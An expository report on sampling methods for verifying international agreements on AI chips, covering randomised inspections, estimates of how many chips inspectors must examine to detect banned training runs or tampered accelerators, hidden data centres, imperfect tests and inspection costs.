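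The minimum average of 2.4 visits a year is enough only if the inspector decides independently each month whether to visit. The chance of a visit must be at least 20% in every month, whatever has happened before, and if it were ever higher, the yearly average would exceed 2.4. In the model with compulsory violation, the inspector could also make two visits in 60% of years and three in the rest, but a producer free to comply would wait for the third visit and then cheat.

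Random draws make the workload unpredictable. With a 20% chance of a visit each month, about 7% of years have no visits and another 7% have five or more. A budget capped at six visits a year turns the plan back into a quota, although the chance of using all six before December is only about 1.2%. An inspectorate that covers ten similar factories can plan more easily, since its yearly total would average 24 visits with a standard deviation of only 4.4.

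Some margin is also advisable, because at exactly 20% the producer is indifferent between altering a batch and complying. A draw of 25% means three visits a year on average and still deters if the gain is up to a third larger than the inspector assumed. If a visit detects an altered batch only half the time, the minimum doubles to 40%, or an average of 4.8 visits a year.

Inspectors can make fewer visits if they test more chips at each one. When 1% of a large batch is altered, testing 23 chips from every monthly batch is enough to deter cheating and takes 276 tests a year. Testing 299 chips from about 21% of the batches deters equally well with an average of 2.5 visits a year instead of 12, but takes about 755 tests.

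As with a draw of individual chips, the producer has to declare the serial numbers before the selection is made, and it should hold the finished batch until the inspector has tested or released it. Otherwise it could wait for the selection and alter only the batches that were not chosen. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall inspection frequency and a public randomisation device instead of a number of visits. The producer could then verify that the draws were fair, and the inspector could not quietly skip inspections to save money.

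## Two estimates of how many AI chips must be inspected

After a chip passes every test at the factory, its owner can still disable its usage meter, move it to a secret site or use it to train an AI model that an agreement forbids. Two studies estimate how many chips already in use inspectors would have to examine to catch such violations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes searching a random sample of chips for traces of a banned training run. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers altered and missing chips. Both use attribute sampling with an acceptance number of zero.

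### Traces of a training run

Companies train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each chip holds part of the weights in its memory. In Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware copies this part at random times and records a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The owner can't predict when this will happen, so it can't swap in harmless weights beforehand.

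The owner must also keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the owner must produce the matching record and show that the training it describes would have produced those weights. The record also reveals whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too much computation. Shavit suggests checking the records on a computer cluster that both sides trust, so that the inspector never sees the data or the model.

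Chips could report their hashes remotely, but an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Most such attacks leave damage that would be almost impossible to hide from an inspector. The inspector therefore checks the serial number of each selected chip, reads its hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The inspection can happen in the data centre, or the owner can send the server to a neutral site.

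Checking the training records is the least developed part. Shavit describes the existing methods as heuristic and leaves a provably secure one to future work. Some chips would need an exemption, because firmware can't yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The sample size calculation assumes that inspecting any chip with a trace of the banned run will reveal the violation.

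### Shavit's equation

The equation has eight symbols. The last column gives the values in Shavit's main examples.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Computation above which the rules apply, in arithmetic operations (FLOP) | Varies |
| a | Operations one chip can perform per day | 8.64 × 10^19, for an Nvidia H100 |
| C | Number of chips the owner has | 1,000 to 10 million |
| T | Length of the training run, in days | 30 |
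| T_m | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| f | Average number of copies each chip makes per day | 0.1 |
| p | Required detection probability, or 1 − β | 90% |
| s | Number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |

The derivation follows the same logic as the IAEA's formula for containers of uranium.

1. To perform H operations in T days, the owner needs at least H/(aT) chips. A randomly chosen chip took part in the run with probability H/(aTC).
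2. Copies occur at random at an average rate of f per day, so a participating chip makes no copy in T_m days with probability e^(−f × T_m). With the values in the table this is e^(−3), or 5%, and the other 95% of participating chips hold at least one trace.
3. The inspection of one random chip therefore reveals the run with probability q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)).
4. A run of T days spans T/T_m monitoring periods with s inspections in each. All of them miss the run with probability (1 − q)^(s × T/T_m).
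5. This probability must be no larger than 1 − p. Solving for s gives

s ≥ ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q) × T_m/T.

(Shavit's appendix prints the inequality the wrong way round, which would make s a maximum. The main text has it right.)

Copies from the first H operations do not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped training at the limit. The equation therefore applies to the second H operations of a run at least twice as large as the rules allow. To catch runs at the limit, an inspector has to halve H, which roughly doubles the sample. Shavit argues that smaller excesses may matter little, because a model's performance improves slowly with extra computation.

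Suppose the limit is 3.14 × 10^23 operations, the amount OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3, and the owner has 100,000 chips. A 30-day run of that size needs only 121 of those chips. One random inspection has a 0.115% chance of revealing the run, so the inspector has to examine about 2,000 chips a month, or 24,300 a year.

The next table gives Shavit's figures for inspections per year, with the exact result of the equation in brackets where it differs noticeably. The first three rows are past models, and the rest are projections for larger models.

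| Model | H (FLOP) | Chips for a 30-day run | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 121 | 243 (229) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 222 | 132 (118) | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 988 | 29 (10) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,820 | 7 (impossible) | 771 (758) | 77,200 |
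| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10^26 | 49,000 | – | 60 (45) | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | 5 million | – | – | 58 (43) |

The printed figures seem to come from a linear approximation, which replaces ln(1 − q) with −q. The approximation is accurate when a run uses a small share of the owner's chips, but it gives figures that are too high when the run uses a large share. The figure of 7 is for a run that can't happen in 30 days, since 1,000 chips would need 115 days to finish it. All of them would be busy throughout, so almost any chip the inspector picked afterwards would hold a trace.

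The number of inspections needed also depends on how often chips copy their weights. If they copied them once every 100 days on average instead of once every 10, only 26% of the participating chips would hold a trace after a month, and the number of inspections would rise from 24,300 to about 89,000. Copying more often than once every 10 days would help little, since 95% of the participating chips already hold a trace at that rate, and each copy briefly interrupts training.

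### Fewer chips for longer, or more for less time

An owner might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is then less likely to include one of those chips, but the run also goes through more inspections, and the two effects almost cancel out.

For example, suppose that a one-month run occupies 20% of the chips, that every participating chip holds a trace, and that the inspector examines 10 chips a month. The detection probability is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89.3%. If the owner uses half as many chips for two months, the probability is 1 − 0.9^20, or 87.8%. With a tenth as many chips for ten months, it is 86.7%. As the owner spreads the same work over more months, it falls toward a limit of 86.5%.

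Shavit finds that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the detection probability by less than 5% if the run would originally have used at most a fifth of the chips. The loss can be larger for bigger runs. For example, a Chinchilla-1T run takes up about half of 100,000 chips for a month. With the exact figure of 45 inspections a year, the inspector would have a 90% chance of detecting it if it lasted a month, but an 83% chance if it lasted a year. The printed figure of 60 keeps the probability at 90% or more for a run of any length, because the exact formula approaches the linear one as runs get longer. An inspector who doesn't know how long a run will take should therefore use the linear approximation.

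The opposite strategy is to use more chips for less time, in the hope that many will never copy their weights during the run. Shavit proves that this always makes detection more likely. For example, a run on 1,000 chips for 30 days produces about 3,000 copies, which leave traces on about 950 chips. A run on 10,000 chips for 3 days produces the same number of copies, but they leave traces on about 2,600 chips.

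Several owners could also pool their chips, each contributing too few for an audit of that owner to detect. Shavit proposes treating all owners in the world as one. This requires a larger sample, so Shavit considers it feasible only for the largest runs. For runs of about 10^25 operations, and with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

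The rate of 1,000 a year is an assumption, because nobody has yet inspected AI chips on this scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive. It also cites an auditing framework whose highest level, which includes destructive tests of hardware samples, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Baker's estimate for altered and missing chips

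Baker starts from a hypothetical treaty that requires AI chips to have certain features and states to report where each chip is. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from these reports, ask to see the chips and check them for tampering. The number of examinations needed per year is

F × ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − M/N),

where N is the number of chips, M the number needed for a serious violation, and F how many times a year the inspectors repeat the exercise. The derivation is the same as for Shavit's equation, with M/N, the chance that a random chip is in violation, in place of q. The formula treats the draws as if inspectors could pick the same chip twice, which makes the sample very slightly larger than necessary.

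Baker assumes that a serious violation would involve between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. For comparison, Google used about 6,000 chips for two months to train PaLM. Baker sets N at 2.5 billion, a deliberately extreme number. With p at 90% and one round a year, the formula gives between 58,000 and 580,000 examinations.

Baker then compares this with the IAEA's workload in three ways, to see whether states have already accepted inspections on a similar scale.

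| Measure | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sites or visits | 2,900 inspections a year | 100 to 1,000 large data centres |
| Items examined per year | 25,000 seals and about 140,000 other items | 58,000 to 580,000 chips |
| Lost output, as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The estimate of 140,000 items assumes that inspectors visit 80% of 700 facilities and check 250 items at each. The last row assumes that a nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, and that examining one AI chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. It also assumes, conservatively, that AI chips produce the world's entire economic output. Baker concludes that the direct costs would be lower than those of nuclear inspections or, if higher, less than ten times as high, but warns that the calculations are extremely rough.

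The number of items to inspect gives little indication of the effort each one takes. Checking that a seal is intact takes minutes, but nobody knows how long it would take to establish that a state hasn't tampered with an accelerator. The share of output lost to inspections, however, doesn't depend on the size of the stock. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 tampered chips, inspectors must examine about 0.023% of the stock, whether it contains a million chips or a billion.

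### The estimates with today's chips

The actual stock is far smaller than 2.5 billion chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. With that total, Baker's formula gives about 4,650 examinations if 10,000 chips are in violation and 464 if 100,000 are. The IAEA's 1982 formula gives nearly the same results, 4,651 and 466. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, five inspectors could examine the larger sample.

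The smaller sample of 464 examinations also gives inspectors a 20.5% chance of detecting the smaller violation, by finding at least one of the 10,000 altered chips. That is just enough to deter the producer in the earlier example, who would lose four times the possible gain if caught.

The total of 20.2 million is for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives roughly 20 million for that date. Production has continued to grow, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity in a year. If the number of chips also grew 2.6-fold during 2026, it would reach about 52.5 million.

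| Chips in violation | 20.2 million chips (end of 2025) | 52.5 million (projection) | 2.5 billion (Baker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,650 | 12,100 | 580,000 |
| 100,000 | 464 | 1,210 | 58,000 |

These totals are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The sample size would change by the same factor. Inspectors would also need access to chips in warehouses and in transit, because Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating.

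An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, and a Google TPUv7 chip provides about 2.3 of them. At the end of 2025 the number of physical chips happened to be close to the number of H100-equivalents, but a violator would pick the most powerful chips. About 4,350 TPUv7s provide as much computing power as 10,000 H100s, and inspectors would have to examine about 10,700 of the 20.2 million chips to find one of those TPUv7s. The same problem arises with unequal uranium containers. Inspectors can solve it by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing power, which brings the sample back to about 4,650.

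Concentrated ownership simplifies access. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents. If an owner of that size held 10,000 altered chips, inspectors would need to examine about 1,150 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one. If it held only a quarter of the altered chips, the same sample would have a 44% chance. Examining that same share of every owner's chips brings the overall chance back to 90%, however the altered chips are divided among the owners.

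Shavit's estimate depends mainly on the limit an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation. The next table applies Shavit's equation to those limits, with 20.2 million chips as fast as an H100 and a 90% chance of detection within 30 days.

| Limit on training (FLOP) | Proposals with this limit | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
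|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 | 1.54 million | 1,540 |
| 10^25 | 1 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 1,530 | 2 |

The strictest limit would take more than five times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021. These numbers are too low for companies that train with 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI says major AI developers now do. Shavit's H100 speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. A banned run then needs about half as many chips, so inspectors must sample about twice as many. But Shavit also assumes that chips run at their full theoretical speed. Real training is slower and takes more chips, so a banned run is easier to find.

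### Chips outside the declared population

Both formulas assume that the inspectors have a complete list of chips. If an owner runs 10,000 chips that aren't on the list, the detection probability is zero however many listed chips the inspectors examine. If 5,000 of the 10,000 are unlisted and the other 5,000 are listed but altered, the 4,650 examinations have a 68% chance of finding a violation instead of 90%.

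The IAEA's experience suggests that violators would exploit this gap. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards, the agency's standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never carried them out. Several states instead built secret sites, which the agency repeatedly failed to detect. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections.

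Under the standard agreements, the agency had little power to look for secret sites. In practice, it could request a special inspection only if it had credible evidence of a violation, and it did not begin using satellite images until the 1990s. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated undeclared facilities. It learned of those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system, though an undiscovered site would not appear in the record.

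AI chips may be easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but located data centres for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a hundred times as many as Baker's smaller violation requires.

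Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those of a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. These results are for sites that nobody tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state hides its chips, other states can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Baker uses the same range for a serious violation.

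At full theoretical speed, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in 12 days, enough to break the two stricter limits in the table. Reaching 10^27 would take more than three years.

Smuggled chips are an obvious source for such a site. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A violator would need only 1.5% of those 660,000 to equip a site with 10,000.

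Inspectors can close part of the gap by drawing the sample from the factory's records instead of the owner's. Shavit proposes a directory that follows each chip from the production line to its final owner and records every resale. If inspectors select a serial number and the owner can't produce the chip, its absence counts as a defect, so a hidden chip is as easy to detect as an altered one. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require a similar directory. Owners would have to announce transfers at least 14 days ahead, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Without such rules, an owner could claim that a missing chip had just been sold or scrapped.

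This works only if the register is accurate. If one entry in a thousand were out of date, a sample of 4,650 would include four or five chips that weren't where they should be, and an inspector with an acceptance number of zero would raise an alarm every year.

An accurate register of new chips seems achievable. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secret supply chain as very difficult to build. Chips already sold are harder to register. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, they will provide only 15% of the total after two years. But 10,000 hidden chips could still do as much training as they can now, and better algorithms will reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model.

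Inspectors have to rely on other sources to find those chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the search for hidden data centres as separate from checking declared ones. They propose whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews, none of which depends on a list of chips. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a secret site and how loyal they are.

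The chance of finding a secret site also limits how much inspectors gain from a larger sample. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 30% chance of finding a site with 10,000 chips within a year. Inspectors have the same chance of finding altered chips on the register if they examine 721 chips. If they examined 4,650, tampering would become much riskier, but a violator could still build a secret site and have a 70% chance of escaping detection. The extra examinations would help only if a secret site were much more expensive than tampering, or if the violator could not obtain unregistered chips.

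## Testing a batch of new accelerators for a missing feature

New chips are easier to inspect than chips already in use, because the inspector can start from a complete list. A packaging plant joins processors and memory into finished accelerators, so the whole batch is in one building for a short time. Suppose an agreement requires each accelerator to contain a usage meter, and a plant declares a batch of 100,000. The inspector draws serial numbers at random, tests those chips and counts a single missing meter as detection.

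The IAEA's formula for containers of uranium also works here. If d of the N chips are altered and the inspector accepts a probability β of missing them all, the inspector tests n = N(1 − β^(1/d)) chips, rounded up. The table gives the sample sizes for a β of 5% and an error-free test.

| Altered chips | Share of the batch | Chips to test for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
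| 100 | 0.1% | 2,952 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,887 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

As long as the sample is a small part of the batch, the number of tests the inspector needs is about three divided by the share of altered chips. If 1% are altered, that is 3/0.01, or 300 tests. Batch size hardly matters if the share stays the same. Detecting a 1% share takes 296 tests in a batch of 10,000 and 300 in a batch of a million. As with uranium, the sample grows with the batch only if the number of altered chips stays the same.

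The more accurate version in the IAEA manual gives 29 tests instead of 30 for 10,000 altered chips, and 298 instead of 300 for 1,000.

### How many altered chips should count

The IAEA can base its goal amount on the material needed for a bomb. AI chips have no such physical threshold, so the parties to an agreement have to choose one. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) discusses a similar choice for the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The parties would have to decide how many hidden warheads the inspections should detect, with what probability and within what time. Huber warns that extreme choices usually lead to very poor performance or enormous costs.

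The number of compromised chips that matters depends on what a violator could do with them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses accelerators with a built-in security processor that can prove how the chip was used or block forbidden uses. Evading rules on the development of AI models would require a large number of compromised chips. A few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or running a model, though only on a small scale. A violator might need only one to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

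If the agreement only limits large training runs, the goal amount can be in the thousands. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips working for multiple months. An inspector needs 60 tests to detect tampering if 5,000 chips in the batch have been altered. The goal amount should fall as chips become more powerful. For example, if it is set at the computing power of 10,000 H100s, only 4,350 of Google's TPUv7s are needed to reach it, so the sample rises from 30 chips to 69.

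A violator can also collect altered chips from several batches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. A run could also use chips from different months' production. Suppose the plant ships one batch a month and the goal amount is 10,000 altered chips a year. The producer could put about 833 in each batch. Testing 30 chips per batch would have a 22% chance of catching the producer in any one month, but a 95% chance over the year.

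By then, many of the altered chips would be in use. There is a 22% chance that the first six batches, with about 5,000 altered chips in total, all pass. If the parties want a 95% chance of detection in the first batch, they have to set the goal amount at 833 altered chips per batch, which takes 359 tests instead of 30.

When a single altered chip is dangerous, sampling is the wrong method. An inspector who has to test 95,000 of 100,000 chips may as well run a test cheap enough to use on all of them. For their security processors, Aarne and Petrie propose that someone other than the manufacturer run automated tests on every processor, and that inspectors test a random thousandth of the finished devices much more thoroughly.

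Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in a thousand would have a 63% chance of exposing a producer who compromised 1,000 devices. (The formula gives the chance that the sample contains at least one compromised device, although a footnote describes it as the chance that the sample contains none.) In the batch of 100,000, the inspectors would test 100 chips. Their chance of detection would be 10% if 100 chips were altered, and would reach 95% only if about 3,000 were.

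### Tests that miss some altered chips

A real test may overlook an alteration. Let q be the probability that the test recognises an altered chip. A randomly chosen chip then reveals the violation with probability qd/N, because it has to be altered and the test has to notice. The chance that n tests all miss is about

(1 − qd/N)^n.

If 1,000 chips are altered and the test detects half of the altered chips examined, the inspector needs 598 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one, about twice as many as with a perfect test.

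Huber uses another approximation, (1 − qn/N)^d in the same notation. It gives almost the same answer for small samples and is more accurate when the inspector tests a large part of the batch. To find the sample size, the inspector divides the result of the IAEA's formula by q before rounding.

| Altered chips | Test recognises all | Test recognises half | Test recognises a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
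| 10,000 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 599 | 2,992 |
| 100 | 2,952 | 5,903 | 29,514 |
| 10 | 25,887 | 51,774 | Out of reach |

In the last case, an inspector who tested the entire batch would have only a 65% chance of recognising at least one of the 10 altered chips.

Huber's own example is a fleet of 7,852 satellites, five of which carry hidden warheads. Inspectors examine a random tenth of the fleet with a test that detects a warhead 90% of the time. This gives them a 37% chance of finding at least one warhead, and a perfect test would raise it to about 41%. Huber thinks 37% may be high enough to deter a violator.

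If a test misses half of the altered chips by chance, an inspector could also test each chip twice. Two tests would detect 75% of the altered chips, which would reduce the sample from 599 chips to 399 but raise the number of tests from 599 to 798. Repeating tests makes sense only if chips are harder to obtain than tests are to run.

These calculations assume that each miss is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the producer used one of two equally likely methods to disable the meter in every altered chip, and that the test always reveals one method and never the other. For any single altered chip, q is again 50%, but all the altered chips now pass or fail together. A sample of 599 has a 50% chance of detection, and a larger sample can't improve on that. A producer who knows how the test works will choose the method it can't reveal. An estimate of q is therefore useful only for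 alterations that the inspector has tried out.

### Changing the design instead of individual chips

A producer can alter selected chips, or it can change the shared design so that every chip has the same weakness. If it changes the design, d equals N and the chance of a miss is (1 − q)^n. Testing one chip is enough if the test is certain to reveal the change. If each test has an independent 50% chance of revealing it, testing five chips gives a detection probability of 97%. If the test can't reveal it, even testing all 100,000 chips would find nothing.

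*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends a small sample of this kind. International inspectors would evaluate chip designs and confirm that "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" match the intended design. The stated purpose is to check that the producer hasn't built a way around the governance feature into the design. A few chips are enough for this if the inspectors can see the change.

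Testing the same few chips offers little protection if only some chips have been altered. Five perfect tests would have a 41% chance of finding at least one altered chip if 10,000 had been altered, 5% if 1,000 had, and 0.5% if 100 had. The proposal also includes continuous monitoring of chip factories, which could reveal the production of two versions. But an agreement that relied on the sample would have to state how many chips to test, and that number would have to come from a goal amount.

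Inspectors may have to take a chip apart to see a change in its hardware. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory removes the layers one by one, scans each with an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuit. Chip companies already use these methods to analyse failures and settle patent disputes. The inspectors first check that the physical layout matches the one the producer declared, and then that this layout matches the declared circuit.

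If the inspectors don't trust the designer, they also have to check the declared circuit for hidden weaknesses, because a chip can match its blueprint and still have a weakness that was designed into it. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, into which the National Security Agency has long been suspected of inserting subtle weaknesses. Comparing devices with the published standard could not have exposed such a weakness, because compliant devices would have contained it too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the security components together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

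Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so scanning one could be slow. To save time, a laboratory could prepare many chips, each to show a different layer, and scan them in parallel. This would work well for detecting a change to the shared design, since every chip would contain it. But the laboratory would examine each layer on only one or a few chips. If the producer had changed a single layer in 1% of the chips, a laboratory that used 100 chips for 100 layers would have only a 1% chance of examining the changed layer on an altered chip.

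The laboratory can also save time by scanning only the part of the chip that contains the governance feature, though how much time depends on the design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares several proposals for usage meters. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, while another puts the meter in a single processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The enclosed processor would give the laboratory one small area to scan, but inspectors would have to confirm that the rest of the chip can't bypass it.

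Destroying a few chips can make it easier to test many others. Before taking a chip apart, the laboratory can record how it behaves, such as its power use and signal timing. If the chip turns out to be unaltered, this record becomes a reference for comparing other chips without damaging them. The comparison will have its own q, which inspectors can estimate by trying it on chips they have altered themselves.

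### A meter that undercounts by 1%

A usage meter can also be present and slightly wrong. Suppose that every meter in the batch records 1% less computation than the chip performs. The inspector runs a known workload on each sampled chip and compares the reading with the true amount. This comparison has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, so the inspector has to average the results of many chips. The formula for small thefts of uranium gives

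n = ((1.645 + 1.645) × 2%/1%)² = 43.3,

so 44 chips are enough for a false alarm probability of 5% and a detection probability of 95%. The inspector raises an alarm if the average shortfall exceeds 0.5%.

An undercount of 1% on 100,000 chips hides as much computation as removing the meters from 1,000 chips. If the producer removes meters, the sample of 44 has only a 36% chance of including one of those 1,000 chips. The inspector therefore needs to sample 300 chips to look for missing meters, and can use the same 300 measurements to look for the small undercount. A missing meter is so easy to recognise that the inspector can set the threshold for a single chip far above the measurement error.

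Systematic error is the main difficulty. If the inspector's workload contains 0.5% fewer operations than the inspector believes, every meter will appear to undercount by 0.5%, however many chips are sampled. The next table shows the effect of such an error when the inspector knows its standard deviation and adjusts the alarm threshold to keep false alarms at 5%.

| Systematic error | Detection probability with 44 chips | Chips needed for 95% detection |
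|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 44 |
| 0.2% | 87% | 77 |
| 0.3% | 76% | About 1,700 |
| 0.5% | 53% | Out of reach |

With an error of 0.5%, testing all 100,000 chips would raise the detection probability only to 64%. Better calibration would improve detection far more than a larger sample would.

But the inspector can't calibrate the test with chips from the same producer, because these may contain the same undercount. Baker and colleagues discuss the related problem of a designer overstating or understating a chip's speed. Inspectors could compare the new chips with ones they already understand. For greater precision, they could scan the circuit to learn how many operations it performs per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Either method would give them a count that doesn't depend on the producer's meter.

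No such test exists for an accelerator today because nobody has built a suitable meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies on-chip metering as still needing research and development. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations and memory use, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them. The paper rates these counters as the weakest option against a determined adversary.

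### Conditions for a valid draw

The sample sizes are valid only if every chip in the batch is on the list and the inspector tests the chips drawn. The producer therefore has to declare all serial numbers before the draw. To find chips the plant left off the list, the inspector would have to count the whole batch, including chips the plant rejects as faulty, as IAEA inspectors count the items in a store. Baker suggests that inspectors at chip factories also monitor the exits and install instruments on the production line.

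The producer must not be able to replace a chip after it has been selected. If it could swap every altered chip in the sample for an unaltered one with the same serial number, the detection probability would be zero. If it managed this half the time, the inspector would need 599 tests instead of 300, the same number as with a test that misses half of the altered chips.

Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it electronically and on the chip itself. Someone may still be able to copy the number. *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes how to identify a chip by tiny variations from its manufacture, which act like a fingerprint and are meant to be impossible to clone. To prevent a swap, the plant would have to record the fingerprints of all 100,000 chips before the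 draw, since a fingerprint taken afterwards could belong to the replacement. Inspectors could more simply collect the selected chips as soon as the numbers are drawn.

The people who run the tests may also be dishonest. Aarne and Petrie recommend sending security processors from each production line to randomly chosen testing facilities. Suppose there are four laboratories of equal size, and one secretly works for the producer and passes every chip. With random assignment, a quarter of the altered chips in the sample would go there, and the inspector could compensate by testing 399 chips instead of 300. If the producer could choose the laboratory, a larger sample wouldn't help.

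Inspectors should divide the batch into strata by product, plant and firmware version. This requires almost no extra testing. If the batch consists of 90,000 chips of one model and 10,000 of another, the formula gives samples of 270 and 30 for a goal amount of 1,000, so the total is still 300. Without strata, the sample could miss a small group entirely. If only 100 chips have a particular firmware version, a random sample of 300 from the whole batch has a 74% chance of including none of them. Inspectors would then miss a change to that version, although a single test might have revealed it.

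Production lots are also useful strata. Suppose the 100,000 chips come from 100 lots of 1,000, and the inspector draws three chips at random from each lot. If the producer has altered one entire lot, a perfect test is certain to detect it. A random draw of 300 from the whole batch would miss it about 5% of the time. If the producer has altered 10 chips in every lot, the inspector still has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

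As further protection, Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer as random a selection of chips as possible, so that an accomplice can't order the altered ones. Suppose an accomplice buys 5,000 chips from the batch and wants 1,000 altered ones. With random allocation, the producer would have to alter about 20,000 chips in the batch, and 15 tests would be enough for 95% detection. The protection fails if the accomplice can buy the whole batch, or if other customers are willing to trade their altered chips.

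Finally, a test at the plant cannot detect what happens to a chip later. Aarne and Petrie recommend shipping devices in tamper-evident packaging, which protects them until they reach the customer. After that, someone has to inspect them again or monitor them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests remote video inspections of data centres, with each camera in view of another that records any attempt to tamper with it. It also mentions a system from nuclear verification that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires continuous on-site verification of chip use in declared clusters.

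Firmware is a particular concern because an owner may be able to change it on thousands of chips at once and restore the original before a visit. Baker and colleagues suggest testing chips at random times with queries that only the approved firmware can answer quickly enough, or adding a hardware counter that records when other firmware is running. If inspectors rely on physical visits instead, they need a new random sample each time, and detecting alterations to 1,000 of the 100,000 chips takes another 300 tests.

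### What the tests would cost

The cost of testing a chip depends mostly on whether the chip survives. Epoch AI has estimated that Nvidia's B200 accelerator costs about $6,400 to manufacture, based on its processor, memory and packaging, and that its profit margin is 82%, according to gentic.news. Those figures imply a price of about $35,600. A Morgan Stanley estimate, reported by the cloud company Akash Network, puts a rack of Nvidia's GB300 system at about $3.99 million, with 63% of that for its 72 accelerators, or about $35,000 each.

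The next table uses a price of $35,000 per chip and a manufacturing cost of $6,400. If the producer could have sold every chip it made, a destroyed chip costs it the full price. If it has spare capacity, it loses only the cost of making another. For tests that leave the chip intact, the table uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year. At an assumed cost of $250,000 a year per inspector, that comes to $250 per chip.

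| Chips tested | Destroyed, at the sale price | Destroyed, at the manufacturing cost | Tested without damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1.1 million | $190,000 | $7,500 |
| 300 | $10.5 million | $1.9 million | $75,000 |
| 2,952 | $103 million | $19 million | $740,000 |
| 25,887 | $906 million | $166 million | $6.5 million |
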